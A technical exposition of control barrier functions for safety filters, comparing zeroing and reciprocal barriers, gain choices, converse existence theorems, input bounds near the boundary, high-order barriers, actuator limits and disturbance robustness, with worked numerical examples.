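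A Lipschitz gain fixes most of the problem. With h = x³ and α(h) = γh, the constraint becomes u ≥ −γx/3 for x > 0, so a point that starts in the interior never reaches the boundary. At exactly x = 0, however, the coefficient of u is still zero, and the closed-form filter returns the policy's −1 unchanged. Rounding can extend this failure to a strip near the boundary, because the filter's formula divides by b = 9x⁴, which rounds to zero in half precision once x is below about 0.008. A program that treats b = 0 as meaning the input has no effect would switch the filter off throughout that strip. Using h = x avoids the problem, because then b = 1 everywhere.

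The original failure remains after a change of coordinates. With y = x³ as the state, h = y has gradient 1, so the gradient condition holds. But the policy's motion becomes y' = −3|y|^(2/3), the equation whose solutions branch at zero, and Nagumo's boundary test does not distinguish the solution that stays in the safe set from the one that leaves. Maghenem and Sanfelice (2019), in *Sufficient conditions for forward invariance and contractivity in hybrid inclusions*, similarly observe that for differential inclusions, which allow several velocities at the same state, the invariance of a closed set depends on how the system behaves outside the set, not on how it behaves on the boundary or in the interior.

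### Reaching the boundary in finite time

The barrier condition permits the fastest approach when it holds with equality, h' = −α(h). Separating the variables gives the time this takes to bring h from h₀ > 0 to zero:

T = ∫ dr/α(r), from r = 0 to r = h₀

If α is Lipschitz, then α(r) ≤ Lr near zero for some constant L. The integral is infinite, and the state never arrives. For α(r) = √r it is finite:

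T = 2√h₀

With this gain and h = x, the wall filter returns max(−1, −√x) in the safe set and again first intervenes at x = 1. A point released at x = 3 reaches x = 1 at time 2, then follows

x = (1 − (t − 2)/2)²

and arrives at the wall at time 4. Its speed falls to zero as it arrives, so it stops there. With the linear gain α(h) = h, the point would still be 0.14 from the wall at that time.

Ames and colleagues remarked in 2016 that a zeroing barrier keeps h above zero at every finite time. This is true for a trajectory that starts in the interior if α is Lipschitz, but their definition also allows α to be the square root function, and then h can reach zero in finite time.

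The point still stays in C if the gain continues outside as α(r) = −√|r| for r < 0. The argument for an open D applies here, but the gradient proof does not apply directly because the filtered velocity −√x has infinite slope at the wall. With the same gain, a point that starts outside C returns in finite time. From x = −0.1, it reaches x = 0 after 2√0.1, or about 0.63, units of time.

A gain need not be Lipschitz to keep h from reaching zero. *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) points to Osgood functions, which can be infinitely steep at zero and still keep solutions of the comparison equation unique. One example is α(r) = −r log r for small positive r, with the natural logarithm. The integral of 1/α(r) down to r = 0 is infinite, so h never reaches zero. But if h starts at 0.1 and decreases as fast as permitted, it falls to about 10⁻²⁰ in 3 units of time.

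Konda and colleagues use the same kind of integral below zero to test whether the state can leave the safe set. They replace α with a continuous function μ that need not be increasing, and require h' ≥ −μ(h) on an open set around C. If μ(0) = 0 and μ is positive just below zero, the inequality allows h to keep falling there. C is still invariant if the integral of 1/μ from −ε to 0 is infinite for every small ε, because h would then need infinite time to fall from 0 to −ε. For x' = x with h = x, the choice μ(r) = −r passes this test, so C is invariant even though states outside it move away. For the cubic barrier, μ(r) = 3|r|^(2/3) and the integral is finite. It equals ε^(1/3), the time that the point, moving at unit speed, takes to go from the wall to h = −ε.

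## How the two conditions are related

Inside the safe set, h and B = 1/h carry the same information, so a limit on how fast B may rise is also a limit on how fast h may fall. To convert the reciprocal condition B' ≤ α₃(h), substitute B' = −h'/h² and multiply by −h²:

h' ≥ −h²α₃(h)

The product h²α₃(h) is zero at h = 0 and strictly increasing, so it is a gain function and the result is a zeroing condition. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) derives the same formula with a correction for random noise, and this correction is zero when there is no noise.

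The logarithmic form has B' = −h'/(h + h²), so its condition becomes h' ≥ −(h + h²)α₃(h). With the usual choice α₃ = γ/B, the gains are γh³ for the inverse form and γ(h + h²)/log(1 + 1/h) for the logarithmic form. For γ = 1, the fastest permitted fall of h is:

| h | Zeroing, α(h) = h | Inverse form | Logarithmic form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.0022 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.046 |
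| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 42 |

Both reciprocal forms are stricter than the linear gain near the boundary and looser farther from it. The inverse form becomes looser when h exceeds 1, and the logarithmic form when h exceeds about 0.35.

These crossover points depend on the units of h, so comparing the two conditions at equal γ means little unless the scale is fixed. Suppose γ is 1 and the point is half a metre from the wall. In metres, the linear gain permits 0.5 metres per second and the cubic gain 0.125, so the reciprocal rule is stricter. In centimetres, the linear gain permits 50 centimetres per second and the cubic gain 125,000, so the reciprocal rule is looser.

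A filter built on 1/h with α₃(h) = γh and a zeroing filter with α(h) = γh³ return the same input at every interior state. For noise-free systems, much of the difference between the two kinds of barrier therefore comes from the gains that engineers usually pair with them. The rest comes from behavior at h ≤ 0, where only the zeroing version is defined. At x = −0.1, the rule u ≥ −x³ still requires a small speed toward the boundary, 0.001. Halving the distance to the boundary then takes 150 units of time, compared with 0.7 with the linear gain.

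The boundary matters more when the barrier also depends on velocity. For the accelerating point, whose input is u = v', take h = σ(v)x, where σ is positive and bounded, with a slope that is never zero. Inside the safe set the input affects h', so 1/h can serve as a reciprocal CBF. At x = 0, however, h' = σ(v)v whatever the input, and this is negative if the point is moving towards the wall. Ames and colleagues stated in 2016 that a product of this kind is a zeroing CBF on all of C, but it is one only in the interior. Han and Wang say they use the reciprocal version because of this loss of control at the boundary.

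### How fast each rule lets the point approach

If the point starts at x = 1 with γ = 1 and the learned policy pushes it toward the boundary as fast as each condition allows, x follows e^(−t) under the linear zeroing gain and 1/√(1 + 2t) under the inverse reciprocal rule. At time 10, x is about 0.00005 under the linear gain and 0.22 under the inverse rule. Under the inverse rule, the point would need about 240 million units of time to get as close to the boundary as it does by time 10 under the linear gain.

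Further from the boundary, the order reverses and the inverse rule allows higher speeds than the linear gain. If the policy could request any speed, the point could go from x = 3 to x = 1 in 0.44 units of time under the inverse rule, compared with 1.1 under the linear gain. This makes no difference to the policy in the running example, which always requests a speed of 1.

The slow approach is due to the cubic gain, not to the infinite value at the boundary. To see this, translate in the other direction. Substituting B = 1/h into h' ≥ −γh gives B' ≤ γB, which lets B grow exponentially and is not a reciprocal condition. But a different B works. Let c be an upper bound on h, and define

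Φ(h) = ∫ dr/α(r), from r = h to r = c

This is the shortest time in which the zeroing condition would let h fall from c to its present value, so along any permitted trajectory Φ grows at a rate of at most 1. If Φ is infinite at h = 0, then B = log(2 + Φ(h)) is a reciprocal barrier, because

B' ≤ 1/(2 + Φ(h))

and the right-hand side shrinks to zero at the boundary. For α(h) = h and c = 1, this gives B = log(2 + log(1/h)). Its condition, with this right-hand side, is exactly h' ≥ −h, so the point follows e^(−t) under a barrier that is infinite at the wall. The barrier grows very slowly: when the point is 0.00005 from the wall, B is only about 2.5.

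If Φ is finite at h = 0, as with the square-root gain, trajectories can reach the boundary, which no reciprocal barrier allows.

The gain also depends on the formula for h. *On Converse Zeroing Barrier Functions*, by Lyu, Xu and colleagues, gives the example x' = −x³, which is how the point moves under the inverse rule. The gain is cubic if h = x, but linear if h = e^(−1/(4x²)), because the same motion then satisfies h' = −h/2. Lyu and colleagues prove that a suitable rescaling of h turns any locally Lipschitz gain into a linear one.

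### When a safe set must have a barrier

A converse theorem starts from a safe system and shows that a barrier exists. Without such a theorem, an engineer or a training algorithm might be searching for a barrier that doesn't exist.

Ames and colleagues show that if C is compact and invariant, then h itself is a zeroing barrier on C. Let α(r) be minus the lowest value of h' over all states with 0 ≤ h ≤ r, which is finite because C is compact. Invariance requires h' ≥ 0 on the boundary, so α(0) ≤ 0. As r shrinks to 0, these states approach the boundary, so α(r) falls towards α(0) and some gain function lies above α.

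The same argument does not work for 1/h. The motion x' = −x keeps the segment from 0 to 1 invariant, but with h = x near zero, 1/h grows at the rate 1/x, while the reciprocal condition limits its growth to a rate that shrinks to zero. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (2025) points out that the example also has no barrier of the older kind, for which h must never decrease. Such an h would start positive and have to tend to zero, which is impossible if it never decreases.

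If the flow points strictly inward everywhere on the boundary of a compact set, both h and 1/h qualify. Ames and colleagues first show that for every whole number k ≥ 1 there is a γ with

h' ≥ −γh^k in the interior

In a thin layer along the boundary, h' is positive, so any γ satisfies h' ≥ −γh^k. On the rest of the set, h stays away from zero, so −h'/h^k is bounded and a large enough γ satisfies the inequality there too. With k = 1, the inequality is the zeroing condition with a linear gain, and with k = 3, it is the reciprocal condition for 1/h.

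Lyu and colleagues ask instead whether trajectories can reach the boundary. They call a system strongly safe if C is invariant and no trajectory from the interior reaches the boundary in finite time. They prove that a system is strongly safe if and only if it has a zeroing barrier with a Lipschitz gain. The theorem assumes only that the velocity field is continuous and that solutions exist for all time, and C can be unbounded.

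A barrier with a Lipschitz gain implies strong safety. The system x' = −x^(1/3) is safe but not strongly safe, because a point that starts at x = 1 reaches the boundary x = 0 at time 1.5 and stops there. It therefore has no barrier with a Lipschitz gain, and it has no reciprocal barrier either.

The converse fails under assumptions this weak. With the Osgood gain −r log r, a point near the wall at x = 0 moves according to x' = x log x. If it starts at x₀ between 0 and 1, its position at time t is x₀ raised to the power e^t, so it never reaches the wall and the system is strongly safe. But this system has no barrier h with a Lipschitz gain. Such an h could decrease no faster than some exponential e^(−Kt). Because h is differentiable and zero at the wall, it is also at most a constant multiple of x near the wall, and x shrinks faster than every exponential.

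The usual CBF assumptions rule this out. If the closed loop is locally Lipschitz, C is compact, and h has a Lipschitz gradient that is nonzero on the boundary, then h' is Lipschitz. Since h' ≥ 0 on the boundary of an invariant set, h' ≥ −Kh throughout C for some K. The construction with Φ then gives a reciprocal barrier, so under these assumptions every invariant set has barriers of both kinds.

### Unbounded safe sets

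Without compactness, h can fail as a barrier even if the flow points strictly inward. The counterexample in Ames and colleagues is

x₁' = −x₂/2,  x₂' = 1 − x₁³,  h = x₂ − x₁²

The safe set is the region on and above a parabola. Differentiating gives

h' = 1 − x₁³ + x₁x₂ = 1 + x₁h

On the boundary h' = 1, so C is invariant. Along the parabola h = 0.01, however, h' is −9 at x₁ = −1,000 and −9,999 at x₁ = −1,000,000. The zeroing condition fails because a gain function assigns a single number to h = 0.01, and no number is large enough for every point on the parabola. The reciprocal condition fails for the same reason, both with 1/h and with the logarithmic form. Trajectories still turn back before the boundary, because h' is positive once h < 1/|x₁|, but the layer where this holds becomes arbitrarily thin towards the left.

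Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, note that this example leaves open whether another function for the same set would work. One does. Let H = (1 + x₁²)h where x₁ < 0, and H = h elsewhere. H is continuously differentiable and has the same sign as h everywhere. For x₁ < 0,

H' = 1 + x₁² + |x₁|h(h − 1) ≥ 1 + x₁² − |x₁|/4 > 0

and for x₁ ≥ 0, H' = 1 + x₁h > 0. H therefore rises throughout C, and both H and 1/H qualify.

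Mestres and Cortés give a similar example with an input: x' = xy + 1 and y' = −y + u, with the safe set x ≥ 0. The function h = x is not a CBF, because xy can be arbitrarily negative at any fixed x > 0. But h = xe^y is a CBF, because it increases at the rate e^y when u = 0.

They also prove that some CBF exists under any of several conditions. One is that a safe controller keeps h above a positive minimum along each trajectory that starts in the interior. They leave the general question open and give an example that their conditions don't cover, the system x' = e^x sin x, where the safe set is every x with sin x ≥ 0. Each point drifts to the right-hand end of its interval, and the drift is faster in intervals further right. This system does have a barrier, h = e^(−2x) sin x, which satisfies h' ≥ −3√h on the whole safe set.

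Another remedy is to keep h and change the gain. Mestres and Cortés let the gain depend on the size of the state, ‖x‖, as well as on h. They prove that h is then a barrier for every safe set where it satisfies the gradient condition. For the parabola, the gain h(1 + ‖x‖) is enough.

*Characterization of Safety and Conditional Invariance for Nonlinear Systems* (Maghenem and Sanfelice, 2019) shows that a locally Lipschitz system whose solutions exist for all time is safe if and only if it has a time-varying barrier.

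### A valid barrier without a usable controller

A CBF guarantees a suitable input at each state separately, but the inputs may not fit together into a continuous controller. Mestres and Cortés show this on the disc h = 10 − x² − y² ≥ 0, with

x' = xP,  y' = yP,  P = ((u − 1)² − (x − 1))((u + 1)² + (x − 2))

The state moves along a straight line through the centre, outward if P > 0 and inward if P < 0. For x < 1, only inputs around −1 make P negative, and for x > 2, only inputs around +1 do. For x between 1 and 2, both groups make P negative, but there are always inputs between them that don't. For example, at x = 1.5, u = −1 and u = +1 both give P = −1.75, while u = 0 gives P = +0.25.

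At every boundary state some input drives the state strictly inward, so h is a valid CBF. But a controller that keeps the state in the disc must use the inputs around −1 on the left of the boundary circle and those around +1 on the right, so its input has to jump somewhere in between. No continuous controller, and therefore no locally Lipschitz one, can keep the disc invariant. Using 1/h doesn't help, because near the boundary its condition permits almost the same inputs.

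The input enters this system nonlinearly. In a control-affine system, the inputs that satisfy the barrier condition at a given state form a convex set, so the average of two such inputs also satisfies it. De Sa and Ames use this to build the smooth controller that a strict CBF guarantees. They choose an input that works near each state and blend these local choices into one function. In the disc example, blending −1 and +1 can give 0, which pushes the state outward.

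Even for control-affine systems, topology can rule out a strict CBF. De Sa and Ames use the fact that a continuous velocity field that never points out of a solid ball must be zero somewhere in it. Consider the system x₁' = u₁, x₂' = u₂, x₃' = x₂u₁ − x₁u₂, and suppose a continuous controller made the velocity point strictly inward everywhere on the ball's surface. Subtracting a small constant velocity (0, 0, ε), with ε ≠ 0, would leave it pointing inward, so the original velocity would equal (0, 0, ε) at some state. But x₁' = x₂' = 0 requires u₁ = u₂ = 0, which makes x₃' zero rather than ε. The ball therefore has no strict CBF, although setting u = 0 keeps every state in it.

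The existence conditions are stricter still when the system must also reach a target. Engineers often pair a CBF with a control Lyapunov function, which some input can always decrease until the state reaches the target. *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, a single function can certify both safety and arrival if and only if there is such a pair for which some input can always satisfy both conditions strictly. Mestres and Cortés show that no such pair exists if the unsafe region has a bounded piece, such as a pillar in the middle of a room. No locally Lipschitz controller can then bring every safe state to the target, which is why filtered systems of this kind can get stuck at unwanted equilibria on the edge of an obstacle.

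## How much control the filter demands near the boundary

A valid barrier guarantees that a safe input exists at each state, but it does not limit the size of that input. Reciprocal barriers do not need large inputs near the boundary for the point whose velocity is the input, contrary to Tan and colleagues' complaint. Some zeroing barriers, however, require arbitrarily large inputs near the boundary, even though h and its gradient stay finite there. With either kind, the required input size depends on how strongly the input can raise h compared with how fast the drift lowers it.

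### Where the smallest safe input can jump

Alyaseen and colleagues study the smallest input that satisfies the zeroing condition. Write N = L_f h + α(h) for the margin when the input is zero. If N ≥ 0, the smallest safe input is zero. Otherwise its size is

‖u‖ = −N/‖L_g h‖

This is the closed-form filter for a policy that always outputs zero. For any other policy k(x), adding L_g h k to N in the same formula gives the size of the correction u − k.

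The formula for the smallest input can break down only where it becomes 0/0. Where L_g h is nonzero, the quotient varies smoothly. Where L_g h is zero, the definition of a CBF requires N ≥ 0. If N is strictly positive there, it is also positive nearby, so the smallest input is zero at and near that state. Alyaseen and colleagues prove that the smallest input is locally Lipschitz everywhere in C except where L_g h and N are both zero, provided that α and the gradient of h are Lipschitz.

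In the interior, a larger α removes these states because it makes N positive there. On the boundary α(0) = 0, so N is just L_f h, and changing the gain has no effect. Changing the formula for h has no effect either. If two CBFs describe the same set and both satisfy the gradient condition, their gradients are parallel at every boundary state, so L_f h and L_g h vanish at the same places for both. A locally Lipschitz learned policy can't add such states on the boundary, because it enters N only through L_g h k, which is zero wherever L_g h is.

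Boundary states with L_g h = 0 are hard to avoid. If the inputs to a linear system cannot push the state in every direction, as when a force changes position only through velocity, some direction is perpendicular to every available push. If C is also compact and convex with a smooth boundary, the normal to the boundary points in that direction at some state, and L_g h is zero there. The filter is still continuous at such a state if L_f h is positive. But if C is compact and h is a weak CBF, meaning that its condition fails somewhere in every open set containing C, then L_f h is also zero at one or more of the boundary states where L_g h = 0.

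### Two discs

Both examples in Alyaseen and colleagues use a point with position p and velocity v and the barrier h = 1 − p² − v², so C is the unit disc in the plane of position and velocity. In the first, the input is the acceleration, v' = u. Then L_f h = −2pv and L_g h = −2v, and both are zero at the boundary states (1, 0) and (−1, 0). With α(h) = h and v > 0, the smallest input where N < 0 has size

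|u| = p − h/(2v)

This is never more than 1. If the state approaches (1, 0) along the circle, h is zero and |u| = p tends to 1. If it approaches along the horizontal axis, v is zero, N is positive and the smallest input is 0. The filter's output is therefore discontinuous at (1, 0), but bounded.

In the second example the input loses its grip as the point slows down: v' = v²u. Now L_g h = −2v³, and the size becomes

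|u| = p/v² − h/(2v³)

On the circle, the required input has a magnitude of about 100 at v = 0.1 and 10,000 at v = 0.01. No controller with bounded input can keep the point in the disc if it starts with v > 0. If |u| never exceeds some limit M, the velocity falls no faster than v' = −Mv², so v ≥ v₀/(1 + Mv₀t). The point then travels at least ln(1 + Mv₀t)/M by time t, which grows without limit, so it eventually leaves the disc. A reciprocal barrier for the same disc would also need unlimited input.

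Alyaseen and colleagues distinguish the two cases without solving for u by comparing how fast −N and L_g h change as the system moves away from the suspect state. As v increases from (1, 0), −N grows at rate 2 in both examples. In the first, ‖L_g h‖ also grows at rate 2, so the quotient −N/‖L_g h‖ tends to 1. In the second, ‖L_g h‖ grows at rate 0, so the quotient tends to infinity. In general, the input is unbounded if N falls and L_g h is unchanged to first order in some direction into C or along its boundary. The input is bounded if N rises in every such direction that leaves L_g h unchanged to first order. The test is inconclusive when neither quantity changes to first order.

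### When the input is a force

Most robots have motors that produce forces, while their safety limits concern positions. For the accelerating point, x'' = u, the zeroing condition on h = x is v ≥ −α(x), which does not contain the input. A high-order barrier treats this inequality as a second safe set and applies the barrier condition to it. Define

ψ = h' + α₁(h)

and require ψ' ≥ −α₂(ψ). For the point, ψ = v + α₁(x), so ψ' = u + α₁'(x)v and the condition becomes

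u ≥ −α₁'(x)v − α₂(v + α₁(x))

With linear gains γ₁ and γ₂ this is the exponential CBF.

If ψ starts nonnegative, the condition on u keeps it nonnegative. Since ψ ≥ 0 is the zeroing condition for h, h also stays nonnegative if it starts that way. The protected set is therefore only the part of C where v ≥ −α₁(x). With γ₁ = 1, a point 0.1 from the wall is covered only if it approaches the wall no faster than 0.1. Tan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any number of derivatives, where the protected set is the intersection of all the sets built this way.

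Within the protected set, the linear version needs very little input near the wall. At a given x, the required braking is greatest when the point approaches at the highest permitted speed, γ₁x. This maximum is γ₁²x, which goes to zero at the wall.

Outside the protected set, the filter can fail even with unlimited force. In a simulation by Moon and colleagues, the filter controls the acceleration of a point that should stay at least 3 metres from the origin, with a wall at 1 metre. The point starts at 25 metres per second towards the origin, and the gains are γ₁ = 4.5 and γ₂ = 0.5. A start at 10 metres is inside the protected set, because the highest permitted speed there is 31.5 metres per second. At 5 metres the limit is 9 metres per second, so the start is outside the set, and the point hits the wall. Constant braking of 78 metres per second squared would have been enough to stop it at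 the wall. The filter begins by braking at about 120 metres per second squared, but the braking it requires decreases too quickly as the point slows down.

Large inputs can also arise far from the boundary. Tan and colleagues consider a point that accelerates in the plane and must stay in a disc of radius d around the origin. With b = d² − ‖p‖², where p is now the position vector and v the velocity vector,

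b'' = −2‖v‖² − 2p·u

At the centre, p = 0, so the input does not affect b''. If d = 1 and both gains are 1, the high-order condition there reduces to 1 − 2‖v‖² ≥ 0. No input satisfies it above a speed of about 0.71, even though the centre is the point farthest from the boundary and ψ is positive. Close to the centre, the required input grows like 1/‖p‖.

To fix this, they replace b with a function of b that rises from zero at the boundary and is flat wherever b exceeds some ξ > 0. The condition then holds automatically in the flat region, so the filter doesn't change the policy's request there. This works if every state where the input loses its effect lies in the flat region and the inputs are unlimited.

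### Protecting fast approaches too

A barrier that covers every state with x > 0, whatever its speed, can require very large inputs. Stopping a point that approaches at speed s within a distance x requires a deceleration of at least s²/(2x) at some moment. At a fixed speed, this minimum grows like 1/x for any controller and any barrier.

Han and Wang aim to cover all these states with a first-order condition. They use the reciprocal barrier B = λ(v)/h, where λ is positive and bounded. The coefficient of u in B' is λ'(v)/h, which is nonzero throughout the interior. Multiplying h by a positive factor σ(v) would not be enough, because the coefficient of u in (σh)' is hσ'(v), which is zero on the boundary. B avoids this problem because it is undefined there.

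The input it requires still grows without limit. For the accelerating point,

B' = λ'(v)u/x − λv/x²

Take the condition B' ≤ κ/B for a constant κ > 0, and suppose that λ falls as v rises. If the point approaches at speed s = −v, the condition becomes

u ≥ λs/(|λ'|x) − κx²/(λ|λ'|)

As x shrinks, the coefficient of the input grows like 1/x and the drift term grows like 1/x², so the drift term divided by the coefficient grows like 1/x. This quotient grows at the same rate for σh, because the coefficient shrinks like x while the drift term stays constant. B equals 1/(σh) with σ = 1/λ, so in the interior the reciprocal barrier has no more control authority than the scaled zeroing barrier. With matching gains, the two filters return the same input.

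The table gives the required braking for a point approaching at speed 1. The high-order barrier has γ₁ = γ₂ = 1, and the scaled barrier has λ = π − arctan(v) and κ = 1.

| Distance x | Least braking that can stop the point | High-order barrier | Scaled reciprocal barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 7.3 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.9 (hits the wall) | 79 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1.99 (hits the wall) | 785 |

The scaled barrier requires about fifteen times the physical minimum input in every row. The required input is large only if the point is close to the wall and still moving fast, because of where it started or because something pushed it. If the filter has controlled the approach from further out, s shrinks roughly like x³ and the required input decreases.

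Han and Wang suggest a logarithmic barrier, ln(1 + λ/h), which slows the growth of both the barrier and the input's coefficient. But it multiplies the drift term by the same factor, so the required input still grows like 1/h.

The sign of λ' also matters. If λ rises with v instead, as with the arctangent that Ames and colleagues suggested, the same condition sets an upper limit on u and makes the point accelerate into the wall. Han and Wang's theorem allows both signs, because it requires only that the input's coefficient is nonzero. In one of their examples, the position must stay between −1 and 1, and λ = 2 + 0.5 arctan(0.3v). This brakes a point heading for the right-hand edge but accelerates one heading for the left. Their simulation starts at 0.8 with a velocity of 2.5 to the right, where the condition requires a deceleration of about 268, although a constant 15.6 would stop the point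 at the edge.

Han and Wang's main example is a wheeled robot with a circular obstacle. Its λ rises with the speed away from the obstacle, which is the wrong sign for the forward input. But λ also depends on the turning rate, so the filter can act through the steering. In five simulated runs, the robot stayed at least 0.2 from the obstacle, and the filter commanded inputs of up to 149. Han and Wang set no limits on the actuators, and they acknowledge that covering the whole interior may simply replace the drawback of a smaller protected set with that of larger inputs.

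Moon and colleagues pay a similar price for their second-order design. They rescale the position to s = (x − 3)/2, which is 0 at the 3-metre mark and −1 at the wall, and require

s'' + 2ζωs' + ω²s/(s + 1) ≥ 0

The last term acts like a spring that becomes infinitely stiff at the wall. The proof uses an energy equal to ω²(s − ln(s + 1)), plus ½s'² while the point is approaching the wall. This energy cannot rise during the approach and would be infinite at the wall, so the point never gets there. In simulations with ω = 2, the point avoids the wall when it starts 5 metres or 2 metres away at 25 metres per second.

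A logarithm grows slowly, so the point has to come extremely close to the wall before the spring stops it. If it starts at 2 metres with ζ = 2 and the condition holds with equality, it stops about 0.05 millimetres from the wall, where the required acceleration is about 300,000 m/s². Steady braking at 313 m/s² would have stopped it within the metre available.

### Limited actuators

Now suppose the brakes can supply a deceleration of at most a. With a = 1, a point at x = 1 approaching at speed 2 needs 2 units of distance to stop but has only 1, so it hits the wall at a speed of at least 1.4 whatever the filter does. *SafeSpace* (2026) notes that constraints taken from a problem's requirements generally allow states like this one, from which a violation is unavoidable. Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025), in *Braking within Barriers*, therefore call the user-specified region the constraint set and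 look for a smaller set inside it that the available inputs can keep invariant.

Input limits don't stop the velocity-controlled point from satisfying the condition as long as they allow u = 0, since stopping always satisfies it. Cruise control also has relative degree one, but input limits can be a problem there. With h = D − τv, a car on the boundary must decelerate at (v − v_L)/τ or more, where v_L is the speed of the car ahead. At 22 metres per second behind a car doing 10, with τ = 1.8 seconds, that is 6.7 metres per second squared, or about 0.7 g. This deceleration is finite and moderate, but it may be more than a wet road allows.

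Far from the wall, the linear high-order barrier can require more braking than the limit a allows. Its largest requirement at distance x is γ₁²x, which exceeds a when x > a/γ₁². For example, with γ₁ = 1 and a = 1, a point at x = 4 approaching the wall at speed 4 is in the protected set, but the condition requires braking at 4, so the filter's optimization has no solution. If the program applies full braking instead, the point still hits the wall at a speed of 2.8.

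The scaled reciprocal barrier fails close to the wall because the filter's optimization has no solution there. With the λ from the table, an approach speed of 1 and a = 10, this happens below about x = 0.76, although the brakes could stop the point from x = 0.05.

A common workaround is a slack variable, which lets the solver violate a constraint for a penalty. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that this guarantees a solution, but not that the solution is safe. Ames and colleagues allow slack only in the performance goal, such as reaching the desired cruising speed, and keep the barrier condition strict. This resolves conflicts between speed and safety, but the barrier condition can still be impossible to satisfy if the brakes are too weak.

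The better remedy is to build the limit into h. For lane keeping with bounded sideways acceleration, Ames and colleagues subtract the stopping distance from the room that is left. For the point approaching the wall this gives

h_F = x − v²/(2a)

and h_F = x when it is moving away. During an approach,

h_F' = |v|(u/a − 1)

so full braking, u = a, always gives h_F' = 0. The zeroing condition with gain γ becomes

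u ≥ a − aγh_F/|v|

which never requires more than a while h_F ≥ 0. Suppose that a learned policy always requests an acceleration of −1, with a = γ = 1, and the point starts from rest at x = 2. The filter first intervenes at x = 1.73, when the speed is 0.73. Full braking would still have been enough as late as x = 1.

Such a function is harder to derive when the other car can also brake. For cruise control, Ames and colleagues give a simple, cautious formula and a more complicated one that yields the largest possible safe set if rolling resistance is ignored. They left barriers with input limits as an open question for general systems of higher relative degree. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) still calls it notoriously difficult to check that a function is a CBF for nonlinear systems with tight limits.

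Even a bounded input can jump, as it does at x = 0 and v = 0, where L_f h_F and L_g h_F are both zero. This is the kind of boundary state that Alyaseen and colleagues identified. A point approaching this state along the curve h_F = 0 must brake fully, while a point at rest just in front of the wall needs no correction at that instant. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) proves that the smallest safe input is continuous if the allowed inputs form a compact convex set and, at every state in the safe set, some allowed input satisfies the condition strictly. The stopping-distance barrier fails the second requirement all along the curve h_F = 0, where even full braking gives h_F' = 0. However, the input jumps only at the end of the curve, where the point comes to rest at the wall.

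When there is no formula for the stopping distance, a computer can simulate it. The backup set method, which the F-16 flights used in a modified form, enlarges a small invariant set by simulating a backup controller for up to a time T. For the wall, the backup controller is full braking and the small set contains the states with x ≥ 0 that are not approaching. The enlarged set is x ≥ v²/(2a) with an approach speed of at most aT, and it grows towards the full stopping-distance set as T increases. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) describes how to construct such sets while the system runs, which ensures that the filter always has a solution.

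The hard part is then finding the first small set. Gacsi and colleagues note that most earlier designs relied on physical intuition and did not always verify that the set was invariant. They construct the set systematically, choosing an ellipsoid so small that the backup controller never reaches its limits inside it. They apply the method in simulation to a car braking with its left and right wheels on surfaces of different grip, where full braking on both sides can spin the car. The method needs an operating point at which the brakes are not already at their limit, so they assume that the driver's steering angle changes slowly. The filter must also satisfy its condition along the whole predicted path, but in practice the solver checks only a finite number of instants, which can weaken the guarantee.

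## Disturbances, model error and sampled control

The derivation of forward invariance so far assumes that the model x' = f(x) + g(x)u is exact and that the filter recomputes the input at every instant, and no machine meets either assumption. These discrepancies matter most at the boundary, where a system under a filtered learned policy spends most of its time.

### A steady push towards the wall

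Suppose a draught carries the point towards the wall at a speed of 0.1 and the model leaves it out, so the true motion is x' = u − 0.1. The point starts at x = 1 with γ = 1, and the policy outputs −1 as always.

The zeroing filter returns u = −x, so x' = −(x + 0.1) and

x = 1.1e^(−t) − 0.1

The point crosses the boundary at t = ln 11, about 2.4, and settles at x = −0.1, where the filter's outward velocity of 0.1 balances the draught.

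The inverse reciprocal filter returns u = −x³, so x' = −x³ − 0.1. The time to reach the wall is the integral of 1/(x³ + 0.1) from 0 to 1, which is about 5.1. The crossing comes later because this filter slows the point earlier. Below x = 0.46, the draught's speed of 0.1 exceeds the approach speed the filter permits. At x = 0.2, the filter has already cut that approach speed to 0.008, so it has almost nothing left to remove.

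The reciprocal theorem no longer applies once the state leaves the safe set, but the program may keep running. For B = 1/x, the condition still reduces to u ≥ −x³ when x is negative, and the point settles at x = −0.46, more than four times as far outside the set as under the zeroing filter.

In general the point settles where α(x) = −δ, with δ the speed of the push. This gives x = −δ/γ for the linear gain and x = −(δ/γ)^(1/3) for the cubic one. Weak pushes favour the linear gain even more: at δ = 0.001 and γ = 1, the depth is 0.001 for the linear gain and 0.1 for the cubic. A square-root gain does better still, with a depth of (δ/γ)². Robustness to a small push therefore depends on how steep the gain is just outside the boundary, where the cubic gain is nearly flat.

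Some model errors do no harm. If the motor overshoots every command by 50%, the zeroing filter produces x' = −1.5x, and the point still never reaches the wall, because the error shrinks along with the command. If a position sensor reads 0.1 too high, the point settles at −0.1. Unlike with the draught, raising γ doesn't reduce this error.

### How far a bounded disturbance can carry the state

The same reasoning works for any system with a zeroing barrier. If the disturbance can lower h at a rate of at most δ, then

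h' ≥ −α(h) − δ

The right-hand side is zero where α(h) = −δ and positive below that level. The state may leave C but not the larger set where h ≥ α⁻¹(−δ), provided the barrier condition holds at least that far out.

Xu and colleagues derived this two-part result from their proof that C is asymptotically stable, under the same assumptions. If a disturbance fades to zero as the state approaches C from outside, as the motor error above does, and is small enough on the way, C remains asymptotically stable. If the disturbance doesn't fade, as with the draught, but stays below some limit, a larger set {h ≥ −ε} is asymptotically stable, where ε increases with the size of the disturbance.

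*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018), by Kolathaya and Ames, turned the second part into a definition. A system is input-to-state safe if there is a gain function ρ such that, for every disturbance no larger than δ, the set {h ≥ −ρ(δ)} is forward invariant. (The "input" here is the disturbance. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) objects to the name for that reason, prefers "disturbance-to-state safety", and traces controllers with such bounds back to a 2006 paper.)

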